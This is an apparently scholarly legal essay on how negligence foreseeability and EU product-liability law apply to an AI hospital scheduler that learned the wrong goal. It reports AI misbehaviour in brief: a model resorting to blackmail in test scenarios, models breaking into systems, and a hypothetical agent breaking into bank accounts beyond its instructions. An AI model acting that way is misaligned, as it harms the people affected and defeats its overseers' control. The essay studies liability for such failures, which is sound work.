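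The extent of the harm is the easiest issue, because it need not have been foreseeable. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned an English worker's lip, the burn led to cancer because his tissue was already prone to it, and he died. His employer had to pay for the death because it could have foreseen the burn. Likewise, the developer would not avoid liability by showing that the man at the hospital had an unusually weak heart and that most patients would have survived the delay.

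Distinguishing the type of harm from the manner in which it occurs is much harder. H2O, a free online library of law casebooks, lists three complications for the basic rule in section 29: an unexpected victim, an unexpected harm and an intervening cause.

The classic unexpected victim is Helen Palsgraf. She was standing on a New York railway platform when two guards pulled and pushed a man onto a moving train, and his parcel fell onto the rails. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper and full of fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they hit her. In *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, Cardozo (1928), writing for the majority, asked whether the guards had been careless towards her, and not just towards the man or his parcel. She lost because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to anyone standing so far away. Cardozo added that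 a person who releases a force known to be destructive may still be liable if it takes an unexpected path, so the odd sequence of events would not by itself have defeated her claim.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the world at large, that a careless act wrongs anyone it injures, and that proximate cause should limit liability. The disagreement matters less in the hospital case, because a patient on the scheduler's list is about as foreseeable as a victim can be.

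Cardozo left open whether someone who carelessly endangers only property must pay for an unforeseeable injury to a person. The Privy Council dealt with a similar problem in *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales. A ship's crew had let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. It drifted under a wharf where men were welding, and about two days later molten metal set fire to floating cotton waste and then to the oil. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. An older English decision, which Andrews had cited with approval, made a careless defendant pay for every direct consequence. The Privy Council abandoned that rule and asked whether damage of this kind was foreseeable. It treated fire as a different kind of damage from fouling,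 so the wharf's owners lost.

The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire sued separately and won in 1966. They produced different evidence, which showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. Since the crew could have stopped the spill at no expense, ignoring even a small risk was careless. The outcome changed because the court took a different view of what a reasonable engineer would have known about oil.

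In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy took one of the lamps to explore, and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell in and suffered severe burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords found for him because somebody could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp.

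The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result soon afterwards in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. A worker had let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten chemicals at about 800°C. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The heat had made the cover release water, which turned to steam. Nobody at the factory had reason to know that this could happen. The injured man relied on *Hughes*, arguing that his employer could have foreseen burns from a splash and that an eruption was just a worse splash. The court held that the eruption was a different kind of accident.

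The last case is *United Novelty v Daniels* (1949), from Mississippi. A young man named Daniels was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, gasoline dripped onto a rat inside one of the machines, the rat ran towards the heater, and the resulting explosion killed him. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, adds that the rat caught fire and ran back into the machine. Daniels's family won at trial, and the employer appealed. The employer argued that nobody could foresee a burning rat, but the court upheld liability because a gasoline explosion was foreseeable, however it happened.

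In all five cases a lawyer could have described the accident so that the other side won.

| Case | Narrow description | General description | Court's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Palsgraf* | A plain parcel explodes and injures someone far away | Guards injure someone on the platform while pushing a passenger aboard | Narrow, so the claimant lost |
| *The Wagon Mound* | Furnace oil burns on open water | Spilled oil damages a wharf | Narrow, so the claimant lost |
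| *Hughes* | Paraffin vapour explodes in a manhole | A child burns himself on an unattended lamp | General, so the claimant won |
| *Doughty* | An unknown reaction makes the liquid erupt | Hot liquid burns a worker after a cover falls in | Narrow, so the claimant lost |
| *Daniels* | A burning rat ignites a machine | Gasoline explodes near an open flame | General, so the claimant won |

The words "type" and "manner" don't predict these results very well. It may be more useful to ask whether a reasonable defendant would have known the thing was dangerous in the relevant way. Everyone knows that paraffin burns and gasoline explodes, so the defendants in *Hughes* and *Daniels* lost even though the accidents happened in bizarre ways. By contrast, the parcel looked harmless, the ship's operators had no reason to think the oil would burn on water, and the employer in *Doughty* had no reason to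 think the cover would react. Cardozo's remark about destructive forces is consistent with this test, but none of the courts adopted it as a rule. *Hughes* and *Doughty* also remain hard to reconcile.

English judges have since leaned towards the general description when someone is physically hurt. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council left a rotting boat on its land, and two boys jacked it up to repair it. It fell on one of them and left him paralysed. The Court of Appeal thought the council could have foreseen only a child falling through the rotten planks. The House of Lords disagreed, because the council could have foreseen that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt somehow.

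### Three descriptions of the hospital death

The man's family could describe the risk as "the system may pursue a wrong goal", which any competent developer could have foreseen, but that description doesn't identify an injury. An agent with a wrong goal might kill someone, waste money or do nothing that anyone notices. A judge following section 29 has to compare the man's death with the injuries that made releasing the agent careless. The description also gives the developer very little idea of what to test. Rane reasons the same way from the burning rat in *Daniels*, arguing that if AI models are known to behave erratically, the particular disaster should not matter. But the court in that case relied on an explosion, which is a harm, whereas erratic behaviour is only a possible source of harm.

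"It may misrank patients at a new site" is more specific. It identifies who is at risk, how they may be harmed and when the danger is greatest. The developer knew that it had trained the agent on records from one kind of hospital and was selling it to another kind. It also knew that patients ranked low wait longer and can die as a result. The death falls within that risk. The developer may still have taken reasonable care, but it would have trouble arguing that this type of harm was unforeseeable.

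The developer would prefer to describe the risk as the agent favouring ambulance arrivals, which the developer probably could not have predicted. Under the ordinary rule this shouldn't matter, because favouring ambulances is only the manner in which the agent came to misrank patients, like the rat's route to the heater.

The developer's best argument is that the case resembles *Doughty*, where a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not. On this argument, the foreseeable risk was ordinary error, such as an agent misreading a blood test or putting two similar patients in the wrong order, but the agent instead worked capably and systematically towards the wrong goal. Researchers do distinguish goal misgeneralization from incompetence, which gives the argument some force. But the patient suffers the same delay either way. The employer in *Doughty* also won because the reaction was unknown,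 whereas models are known to rely on whatever accompanies success, even if nobody can say in advance which feature a model will pick. The hospital case therefore looks closer to *Hughes*. A developer that released the same agent before anyone had recognised this tendency would have had a much better argument.

### Scholars who favour a general description, and those who doubt the test

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, divides AI risks into misuse, capability failures and alignment failures, in which the system has goals people didn't give it. Lior thinks foreseeability is difficult only for alignment failures. Experts constantly warn about them, but the specific failure is extremely hard to foresee, so the outcome depends on how generally the jury describes the failure. The Restatement leaves that choice to the jury's "judgment and common sense".

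Lior argues that the harm need only have been foreseeable in general terms, because AI companies know that the alignment problem is inherent in their technology and sell it anyway. Lior adds that if courts demanded more precision, companies could cite the alignment problem to escape liability altogether and would lose the incentive to take care. Lior also suggests that specialists can make the general risk more concrete. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about neural networks can tell a jury what happens when a scheduling tool puts a cardiac patient last.

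Gabriel Weil, a law professor better known for proposing strict liability, takes a similar view of negligence. According to Abungu, Weil would change the proximate cause analysis to hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks existing law already gives this answer, because negligence requires only that a category of harm be foreseeable. An AI system that does one job can go wrong in a limited number of ways. A diagnostic tool may give a wrong analysis and a driverless car may crash, and the people who develop or rely on these systems know this beforehand. Herbosch compares relying on such a system to taking any other risk, which is negligent if the risk was unreasonable, even if no one could have predicted the exact error.

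Others doubt that foreseeability can work for such systems at all. In Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee argues that AI models find patterns and solutions no human would think of, act faster than any human can follow, and rely on relationships among too many variables for anyone to picture. If the people who built a system can't foresee what it will do, a "reasonable person" can hardly do better. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that if nobody can forecast every way an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which tests or safeguards would be enough.

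Curtis Karnow's doubts extend to the harm as well as the behaviour. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, summarise his view that autonomous robots interact with their surroundings in such complicated ways that neither their actions nor the resulting harms are foreseeable in the legal sense. Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept this for only some machine-learning systems. They report that other writers also expect some systems to cause entire categories of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Such harms would fail even Herbosch's lenient test.

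Bathaee's argument is persuasive about the ambulances, but the law doesn't usually require such an exact prediction. Testing in a new setting can expose faults that nobody predicted, which answers much of Benhamou and Ferland's point. Karnow's argument would be more serious if it applied, but it fits the scheduler poorly. The scheduler only puts patients in order, so the harm it can do is mostly limited to making the wrong people wait. A robot moving around a city, or an agent that can run any program on a computer, can do harm in many more ways.

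### Unpredictability as a design choice

Lior, Weil and Herbosch explain why unpredictability should not defeat a negligence claim. Abungu thinks they do not explain why courts should respond by making foreseeability easier to prove, and argues that the reason is how developers design their systems.

The argument starts from "abstraction", which engineers use to simplify a problem by specifying only what goes into a component, what comes out, and how the two relate. In an example Abungu borrows from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, the designer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the water and beans come from. That choice also limits what the designer feels responsible for.

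AI developers make similar choices. They could use small decision trees or written rules, which people can read. They choose large neural networks because those perform better, and they let training find whatever features improve the score, even though this means they don't know what those features are. They also choose reinforcement learning, which leaves the system to find its own way to earn the reward. Abungu concludes that opacity and autonomy result from developers' decisions, and that it would therefore be unfair to let developers use them as a defence.

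Abungu answers three objections. The first is that opacity is inherent in such complex systems. Abungu replies that developers chose the complexity and often ignored known risks. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models understandable. Abungu regards this as a belated repair by companies that put performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way. Abungu replies that courts have long held that an entire industry's custom can be careless.

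The argument is stronger for some products than for others. No decision tree can hold a conversation or write software, so blaming a chatbot's developer for not using one means blaming it for making a chatbot at all. A hospital scheduler, however, could use a fairly simple scoring system to rank patients. Trained on the same records, that system might also have learned to favour patients who arrived by ambulance, since the fault lay in the data, but a doctor could have read it and seen that "arrived by ambulance" was among the most heavily weighted factors.

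Abungu would use the argument mainly at the duty stage, which judges decide. Jonathan Cardi found in a survey that most state courts that consider foreseeability at that stage ask whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable, and that only a handful consistently ask about a general range of harm. In a state with a highly fact-specific approach, such as New York, the developer could argue that the error came from an unexpected interaction between its agent and the new hospital's data. Abungu thinks a judge could dismiss the case on that basis.

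Abungu would have judges in those states treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent the defendant developed. The man's family would then get past the duty stage without explaining the ranking. In states such as Iowa, which presume a duty unless a policy reason defeats it, Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. States such as Oregon, which in effect always presume foreseeability, would not need to change anything.

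Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the duty stage because nobody takes precautions against harms they cannot foresee. Abungu concedes part of this but replies that the change also gives injured people access to a court and may encourage developers to build more transparent systems. The objection seems weaker against Abungu's own proposal, because the jury would still consider foreseeability when it decided breach and proximate cause. So the proposal also wouldn't settle how to describe the harm. The family could put that question to a jury, where the developer could raise *Doughty* again.

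### Whether a general description leaves any limit

Critics can fairly say that a general enough description makes every harm foreseeable. Lior comes close to illustrating this with the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips consumes the whole earth to do so. Lior takes it to show that catastrophic risks from AI are foreseeable. But if a story that general makes a catastrophe foreseeable, it is hard to think of an AI accident that would not be foreseeable.

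One reply is that the harm must still match the risk. Suppose the walk-in patient had survived the delay, but part of the waiting-room ceiling had collapsed on him. The wrong ranking would be a factual cause, since he would otherwise have been in surgery. But the chance of a ceiling collapse is not a reason to call releasing the scheduler careless. H2O's *Scope of the Risk* quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation in *Paroline* (2014) that proximate cause excludes consequences better described as "mere fortuity". If he had instead caught a serious infection from other patients during the long wait, a jury could decide either way. A court can draw these distinctions if the risk is described as "it may misrank patients at a new site", but not if it is described as "the system may pursue a wrong goal".

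The family must also prove breach. That a type of harm was foreseeable doesn't make the developer careless, if it tested the scheduler properly at the new hospital and the fault didn't show up. Here, though, the level of description matters in another way, because the P in Learned Hand's formula grows as the description becomes more general. The developer would like to count only the chance that its agent would favour ambulances and that somebody would die as a result. But a trial at the new hospital would also have guarded against an agent that favoured morning arrivals, referral letters or anything else. If a reasonable developer would have given these failures the small probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the right figure is roughly their sum:

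$$P \approx p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

Suppose there are thirty such shortcuts, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a death, and take the earlier figures of $10 million for a death and $50,000 for a trial. P × L is $5,000 for ambulances alone, which makes skipping the trial look reasonable, but $150,000 for all thirty shortcuts, which makes it look careless. The larger figure is the right one because a single trial would have covered every shortcut.

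American courts already treat breach in much this way. Abungu repeats Cardi's example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed others to the same range of dangers.

This suggests that the description should cover only the injuries that a particular reasonable precaution would have made less likely. A trial at the new hospital would have reduced misranking, so misranking is a fair description. No single precaution guards against wrong goals in general, so a family that relies on that description has not yet said what the developer should have done. It also helps to ask how a careful developer would have described the risk in writing before release, since the actual cause can seem more obvious after an accident than it was before.

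Abungu relies on different limits. The proposal covers only personal injury, not financial loss, and only agents that work with little or no human oversight. Developers can also still try to persuade a jury at the later stages. These limits would reduce the number of cases, but they don't help a jury choose between a general and a narrow description of the harm.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose models. Herbosch, whose argument depends on systems with specific tasks and recognisable harms, concedes that more autonomous systems may one day cause harm of a kind nobody could foresee. Present-day agents already make it harder to define the kind of harm. If a user asks a model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts, a court could describe the harm as theft, as a computer break-in or as a model exceeding its instructions. A developer that trained the model to write software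 and operate a computer should have foreseen break-ins and could have tested for them. It is less clear that the developer should have foreseen, for example, a hospital losing power because the model shut down a computer it had misidentified as idle.

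## How published research changes what a developer should have known

Courts judge conduct by what a reasonable person could have known at the time, so releasing the hospital scheduler might have been excusable in one year and careless a few years later. The law treats the developer as knowing whatever a reasonable person in its position would have known, even if no one on its staff had thought of it. This is called constructive knowledge. Published research is often the best evidence of it, but courts expect some defendants to have read much more of that research than others.

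### What doctors and manufacturers should have read

On 13 October 1947, spinal anaesthetic left two men paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal accepted the trial judge's account of the cause. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, so that a needle touching the outside would not infect the patient. Phenol seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, injected it along with the anaesthetic. British anaesthetists first read about this danger in a textbook published in 1951, so the judges held that Graham had not been careless in 1947. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the textbook's warning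 could not complain if a court found it negligent.

Graham knew that phenol in the spine was extremely dangerous and inspected every ampoule for cracks, but he didn't know that his inspection could miss one. A developer whose scheduler passes its tests is in a similar position, as long as the developer has no reason to think the tests could miss a wrong goal.

Some other hospitals dyed the phenol a deep colour, which would have shown the leak at once. The company that made the anaesthetic used the same method, and analytical chemists knew about it. Graham could have had the phenol dyed with a one-sentence instruction to a nurse. But he had never heard of dyeing as a precaution, and the judges did not judge him by what chemists knew.

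The same court had been similarly lenient a few months earlier, in *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital*. A patient suffered nerve damage because of the position of his arm during an operation. An article in *The Lancet* had described the danger about six months before, and the anaesthetist hadn't read it. The court rejected the claim because no doctor can read every article. But it thought that ignoring a series of warnings could well be evidence of negligence.

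Manufacturers have to keep up with published research on the dangers of their products. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of the resulting diseases. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a verdict against the companies that had made the insulation and never warned him. The companies argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. But one expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles had appeared before 1935, and the companies' own expert agreed that the danger was fairly common knowledge in the 1930s.

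In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the court holds a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. The manufacturer must keep up with the science, and the court presumes it knows the findings. It must also test its own product and do research in proportion to the danger, without waiting for others to report it. None of the defendant companies had tested their products' effects on the workers who used them. The verdict rested on strict liability, but the court explained that a seller must warn only of reasonably foreseeable dangers, the same standard as in negligence.

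However, in a later asbestos case, the California Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer to defeat a failure-to-warn claim by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the risk (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

The scheduler's developer looks much more like Borel's manufacturers than like Dr Graham. It chose the training method, holds the training records, and can experiment on its own product, whereas Graham was using other people's products between operations. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane takes a similar view of AI companies generally, arguing that ordinary people can't be expected to foresee how these systems behave, so foreseeability depends largely on how diligently their creators investigate. Rane adds that technical research increasingly helps courts decide what those creators should have known.

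### The European defence for risks that science could not discover

European product liability law doesn't require a claimant to prove carelessness. But the Product Liability Directive of 1985 gave producers a "development risks" defence. A producer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation.

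The European Commission sued the United Kingdom, arguing that the British statute made this defence too easy by asking what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to discover. The Commission lost. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice explained that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research from any industry, whether or not the producer had heard of it, as long as it was accessible at the time. The court left national judges to decide what counts as accessible.

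Advocate General Tesauro, the court's adviser in the case, gave an example of research that would not be accessible: a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published only in Chinese in a local journal. He thought the defence could fail if a few scientists had already warned of the danger, even if most saw none. The court endorsed his emphasis on the most advanced knowledge but did not expressly say that a few scientists' warnings could defeat the defence.

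This test is much stricter than the one in *Roe*. A producer in Dr Graham's position could not have used its ignorance of what chemists knew as a defence, and little research is more accessible than an article in *The Lancet*.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly covers software and replaces the old rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Article 11(1)(e) keeps the defence but extends the relevant period to include any time when the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can still supply updates, so a developer that can update its scheduler probably has to keep up with research published after release.

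Member states can also refuse to allow the defence. Article 15 of the 1985 Directive, which legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces, let them make producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart* lists a similar option under the new rules. States may keep existing laws of this kind, but Article 18 allows new ones only for specific categories of product and only where the public interest justifies them. Where a state has removed the defence for a product, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

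### From a theoretical argument to reported incidents

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe an AI system's autonomy as a shield that obscures the foreseeability on which existing law depends. Dated publications help because they show what a developer could have known before its system acted. The publications on unintended goals give developers notice of the risk, with progressively firmer evidence.

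In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a theoretical paper about systems that learn to pursue objectives of their own. In one of its examples, people train a robot to reduce the dust in a room, but it learns the objective of maximizing the dust in its vacuum cleaner. The two objectives can produce the same behavior in training and different behavior afterward. A developer who read the paper would have learned that a high score in training doesn't prove that a system has the intended goal. But the paper contained no experiment demonstrating the problem, and it left open how likely such objectives were to arise in practice. It was also mostly about systems more capable than those of the day, so a company making hospital software could have read it and reasonably concluded that it didn't apply to its product.

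That conclusion became harder to defend in 2022, when Langosco and colleagues' paper appeared at a major machine-learning conference and Shah and colleagues followed with examples from several kinds of system. These experiments put developers on notice that the fault is real, that correct feedback doesn't prevent it, and that the conditions for it are common. They also showed developers how to test for it, by changing something that had stayed the same throughout training. The rate in commercial products remained unknown. A defendant could still argue that a game character running past a coin is very different from software in an emergency department, but that argument is weaker for a company that trains its scheduler by reinforcement learning, because the papers studied that method.

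In 2025, the evidence came from models that companies were selling. Betley and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning could make OpenAI's GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. In May, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail in test scenarios. The disclosure appeared in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model about its tests and known faults. After this, no developer of a large language model could reasonably assume that good behaviour in the situations covered in training would carry over to others. The causes were still open to argument. Bad training examples produced the effect in Betley's experiments, and Anthropic's researchers did not publish their explanation of the blackmail until 2026. The scenarios were also artificial, and nobody had been hurt.

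In 2026, developers reported trouble outside their own test environments. Anthropic admitted that its audits had not warned of anything as severe as its models' break-ins. That admission matters in the way the 1951 textbook mattered after *Roe*, because other developers can learn from it that a familiar inspection can miss the fault, though not which inspection would be good enough. A break-in by a general-purpose agent also reveals little about how a narrow scheduling tool will rank patients, so the developer of such a tool learns less from the 2026 reports than from the game experiments of 2022.

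### Releasing the scheduler in 2020, 2023 or 2026

None of these publications contains the number that Learned Hand's formula requires, which is the probability that this scheduler will kill somebody. But they affect one part of it. Let q be the chance, in a reasonable developer's estimate, that the agent has learned a wrong goal, and let d be the chance that such a fault would cause a death before anyone noticed. Then P = q × d, and a precaution that would catch the fault is worth its cost B when

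$$q > \frac{B}{d \times L}$$

With the earlier figures of $10 million for a death and $50,000 for a trial at the new hospital, and with d at one in twenty, the developer has to run the trial if q is above 10%. A cheaper check, such as scoring urgent walk-in patients separately in the existing records, might cost $2,000, and the developer has to run it if q is above 0.4%. Weak evidence of a risk can therefore be enough to require a cheap precaution but not an expensive one. The table uses invented values of q to show the effect.

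| Year of release | Reasonable estimate of q | Expected loss | $2,000 check of the records | $50,000 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2% | $10,000 | Required | Not required |
| 2023 | 12% | $60,000 | Required | Required, but only just |
| 2026 | 20% | $100,000 | Required | Required |

In 2020, a developer could point out that the only publication on the ladder was a theoretical paper. The family would do better to rely on medical research instead. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The models learned that asthma lowered the risk, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Rich Caruana and colleagues described this in 2015 as a reason to prefer models that doctors can understand. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested a network that detects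 pneumonia in X-rays and found that it did significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons.

A court following *Borel* would expect the maker of a medical scheduler to know this work, even though neither team wrote about goals. The teams warned that a model can learn a misleading pattern from one hospital's patients and then fail at another, which is nearly the same as "it may misrank patients at a new site". So even in 2020 the developer would have had trouble arguing that it had no notice of that risk. Its better argument would be that a reasonable company would still have thought the failure too unlikely to justify a full trial.

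A release in 2023 would be the most contested case. By then, the developer should have known that an agent can be fully competent and still pursue the wrong goal, which undermines any confidence based on good test results. But the experiments didn't measure how often this happens in products. An expert who estimated q at 8% instead of 12% would lower the expected loss to $40,000 and reverse the result.

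By 2026, the developer would have only a very weak argument that nobody had warned it. It could still argue, as a better defence, that it had taken the warnings seriously and tested properly.

The European defence would probably fail in all three years if the court treated the scheduler as a product. The defence depends on whether the knowledge available at the time made the fault discoverable. A trial at the new hospital would have revealed it, and such a trial was possible in 2020 without the research on goal misgeneralization. The defence would be more useful to the maker of a general-purpose model whose fault appears only in a situation that no known test could have reached. A scheduler released in 2026 comes under the new Directive only if it reached the market or entered service after 8 December.

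Research published after release can also matter. Suppose the developer released the scheduler in 2020, still runs and updates it, and the man dies in 2026. Many American states require a manufacturer to warn customers about serious dangers it discovers after a sale, if a reasonable seller would do so. Denning's remark about hospitals that carried on after the textbook's warning also suggests that a developer should act on what it learns after release. A developer that sends an update every month has many chances to do so.

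### Speculative and disputed papers

AI researchers publish far more than any company can read, and much of their writing on danger concerns harms that haven't occurred. If every published worry counted as notice, a claimant could find a paper predicting almost any accident, and foreseeability would exclude few claims. *Crawford* protects defendants from this, but the number of papers isn't a very good test, because one replicable experiment does more to establish notice than ten essays repeating the same theoretical argument.

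It makes more sense to ask what a careful engineer would have done after reading the paper. An engineer who read Hubinger and colleagues in 2019 might well have spent an afternoon checking how the scheduler treated walk-in patients, because the check is so quick, but would not have cancelled a product. Strong evidence is needed only for precautions that are expensive or would keep a useful product off the market.

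A developer may also rely on research that found little danger, and *Borel* suggests how courts will treat such reliance. In 1945, a study of insulation workers in American naval shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that covering ships' pipes was "a relatively safe operation". But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty years or more to show. The researchers warned that their figures did not reflect years of exposure. In 1965, another team examined 1,522 insulation workers and found signs of the disease in almost half, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years in the trade.

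An expert reading the 1945 study should have seen its weakness. A scheduler's good results on patients from the same sort of hospital have a similar weakness. The developer would do much better to rely on a study that tested the scheduler in new hospitals and found no problems. Rane would have courts look for such evidence, and lists independent testing on a representative sample of a model's actual uses as one thing that could rebut a presumption against its creator.

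### Knowing how the story ended

Jurors will read all these papers after the man has died, when a sentence that seemed speculative in 2019 can look like a prediction. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured the effect of hindsight on judgments of negligence in an experiment published in 1995. They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a river flood. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, then asked whether the city had been negligent. Apart from the outcome, both groups had the same information about the risk. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was worth taking, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. In another version, instructions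 warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

Such a shift could easily decide the hospital case. With the figures above, a juror who would have put q at 5% before the death but puts it at 15% afterwards has changed the verdict on the trial without learning anything the developer could have known. The effect is probably worse when the fault is described narrowly, because once someone has explained about the ambulances, it is hard to believe that the engineers didn't see the fault.

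Dated documents are the best protection, and both sides can use them. The family can show that a warning was in print before the release, so the jury doesn't have to imagine what an expert might have thought. The developer can produce a risk assessment it wrote at the time, with its estimates and reasons. Forecasts that researchers recorded before seeing the results are useful for the same reason. In Chen and colleagues' project, leading AI models that only had to forecast the effects of fine-tuning did little better than guessing, which should make a jury suspicious of any expert who testifies that such a result was obvious. This evidence helps a developer argue that the exact fault was hard to predict, but it doesn't show that nobody could have expected a scheduler to struggle at a new hospital.

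### Knowing about a risk without knowing the cure

Most of the research on the ladder is better at showing that a fault exists than how to remove it. A developer who has read it may know that the scheduler could have a wrong goal, but not how to train a scheduler that certainly doesn't have one. Negligence law and European product liability law treat this situation differently.

In negligence, the claimant must show that the developer could reasonably have acted differently. Knowledge of a risk changes what counts as reasonable, and the alternative need not eliminate the risk. The developer could have tested at the new hospital, told the hospital what kinds of patients the training data covered, or kept a doctor in charge of the order. Dr Graham was not liable for failing to dye the phenol because he had no reason to think he needed to. If he had known about invisible cracks, dyeing it would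 have been the obvious precaution, even though nobody could make an ampoule that never cracked.

The European defence is harder for producers to use. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge heard the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfused blood or blood products. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, but argued that they could not detect it in a particular bag. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* reports that the defence failed because the risk was known, whether or not anyone could detect the virus in individual products. According to the Litigation Letter, the judge reasoned that a producer who knows or should know of a defect continues to produce at its own risk.

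A claimant could say the same of AI systems. Developers know that some trained systems have wrong goals, and they can't always tell whether the one they are about to sell is among them. The comparison works fairly well for the hospital scheduler, where the danger is a wrong ranking and everyone understands how that can harm a patient. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the developer may know only that something could go wrong somewhere, whereas the blood suppliers knew exactly which disease to worry about. If a court accepted such a vague risk as "known", hardly any AI developer could use the defence.

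### Warnings that the hospital could read too

Published research also reaches the hospitals and other companies that deploy AI systems, so a developer may reply that the hospital had the same warning. In *Borel*, the asbestos companies argued similarly that the insulation contractors should have warned their own workers. The court rejected this argument. A seller's warning has to be reasonably likely to reach the people in danger, and an intermediary's presence doesn't by itself remove the seller's duty. But the court added that a manufacturer generally isn't liable if an intermediary learns of the danger and deliberately passes the product on without a warning.

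Patients can't read the scheduler's documentation or choose another scheduler, so a warning is useful only if it leads the hospital to act. A general warning that the system may make mistakes would not do that. If the warning says that the developer trained the system almost entirely on urgent patients who came by ambulance, the hospital can see how its own patients differ and what to check. The hospital has this information only if the developer passes it on.

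The developer also cannot assume that the hospital keeps up with machine-learning research. In an asbestos case summarised on Justia, the boiler company Foster Wheeler argued that the injured man, who sold asbestos products, was a sophisticated user who already knew the danger. An appeal court ordered a new trial because the evidence did not show that he knew or should have known of it from his training, experience or position. A hospital is an expert in treating patients, so a court would expect it to notice if sick people were waiting too long, but it would be odd to expect its managers to have read research about a game character and a coin. This would be different if the hospital had its own team of AI engineers, or if it had seen the ranking go wrong and left the scheduler running.

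### What the developer found out for itself

A developer's own findings can make the dates of publication irrelevant. If an engineer had noticed and reported in 2020 that an early version of the scheduler ranked walk-in patients too low, the company would have had actual knowledge of the fault. It couldn't defend itself by saying that researchers had not yet published anything about goal misgeneralization. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, even if the information never reaches the people who decide on the release.

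An internal finding therefore counts against the developer that made it long before it counts against anyone else. When Anthropic's researchers first saw a model attempt blackmail, only Anthropic was on notice, and other developers could have learned of it once the system card came out. Under the European rules, a company's secret test results are not accessible knowledge for its rivals, so a rival could still use the defence, but the producer that ran the tests probably could not. The European Court of Justice's test is based on the general state of knowledge, not on what one company knew. That gives a producer whose knowledge is ahead of everyone else's a narrow argument for the defence, but the reasoning in the hepatitis case would defeat it.

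The family will have to find out what the developer knew. In the United States, they can demand internal documents before trial, including test results and messages between engineers. Under the new European Union rules, once claimants have presented enough to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

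## Whether liability discourages developers from looking for the risk

The man's family can demand only documents that exist. If the developer of the hospital scheduler never ran a trial on walk-in patients, the family has no trial results to show a jury. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore decide not to run the trial, or to run it and tell nobody.

### How a test can hurt the company that runs it

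Ramakrishnan points out that companies have reasons to avoid such tests even without lawsuits, because bad results bring bad publicity and unwelcome scrutiny. In a lawsuit, test results can also help a claimant prove that the product caused the injury and show that the company knew about the danger. Proof that the company knew may entitle the claimant to punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish outrageous conduct. American courts award these for reckless indifference as well as for malice. So a company that gets one worrying result has a reason not to investigate further or publish what it found.

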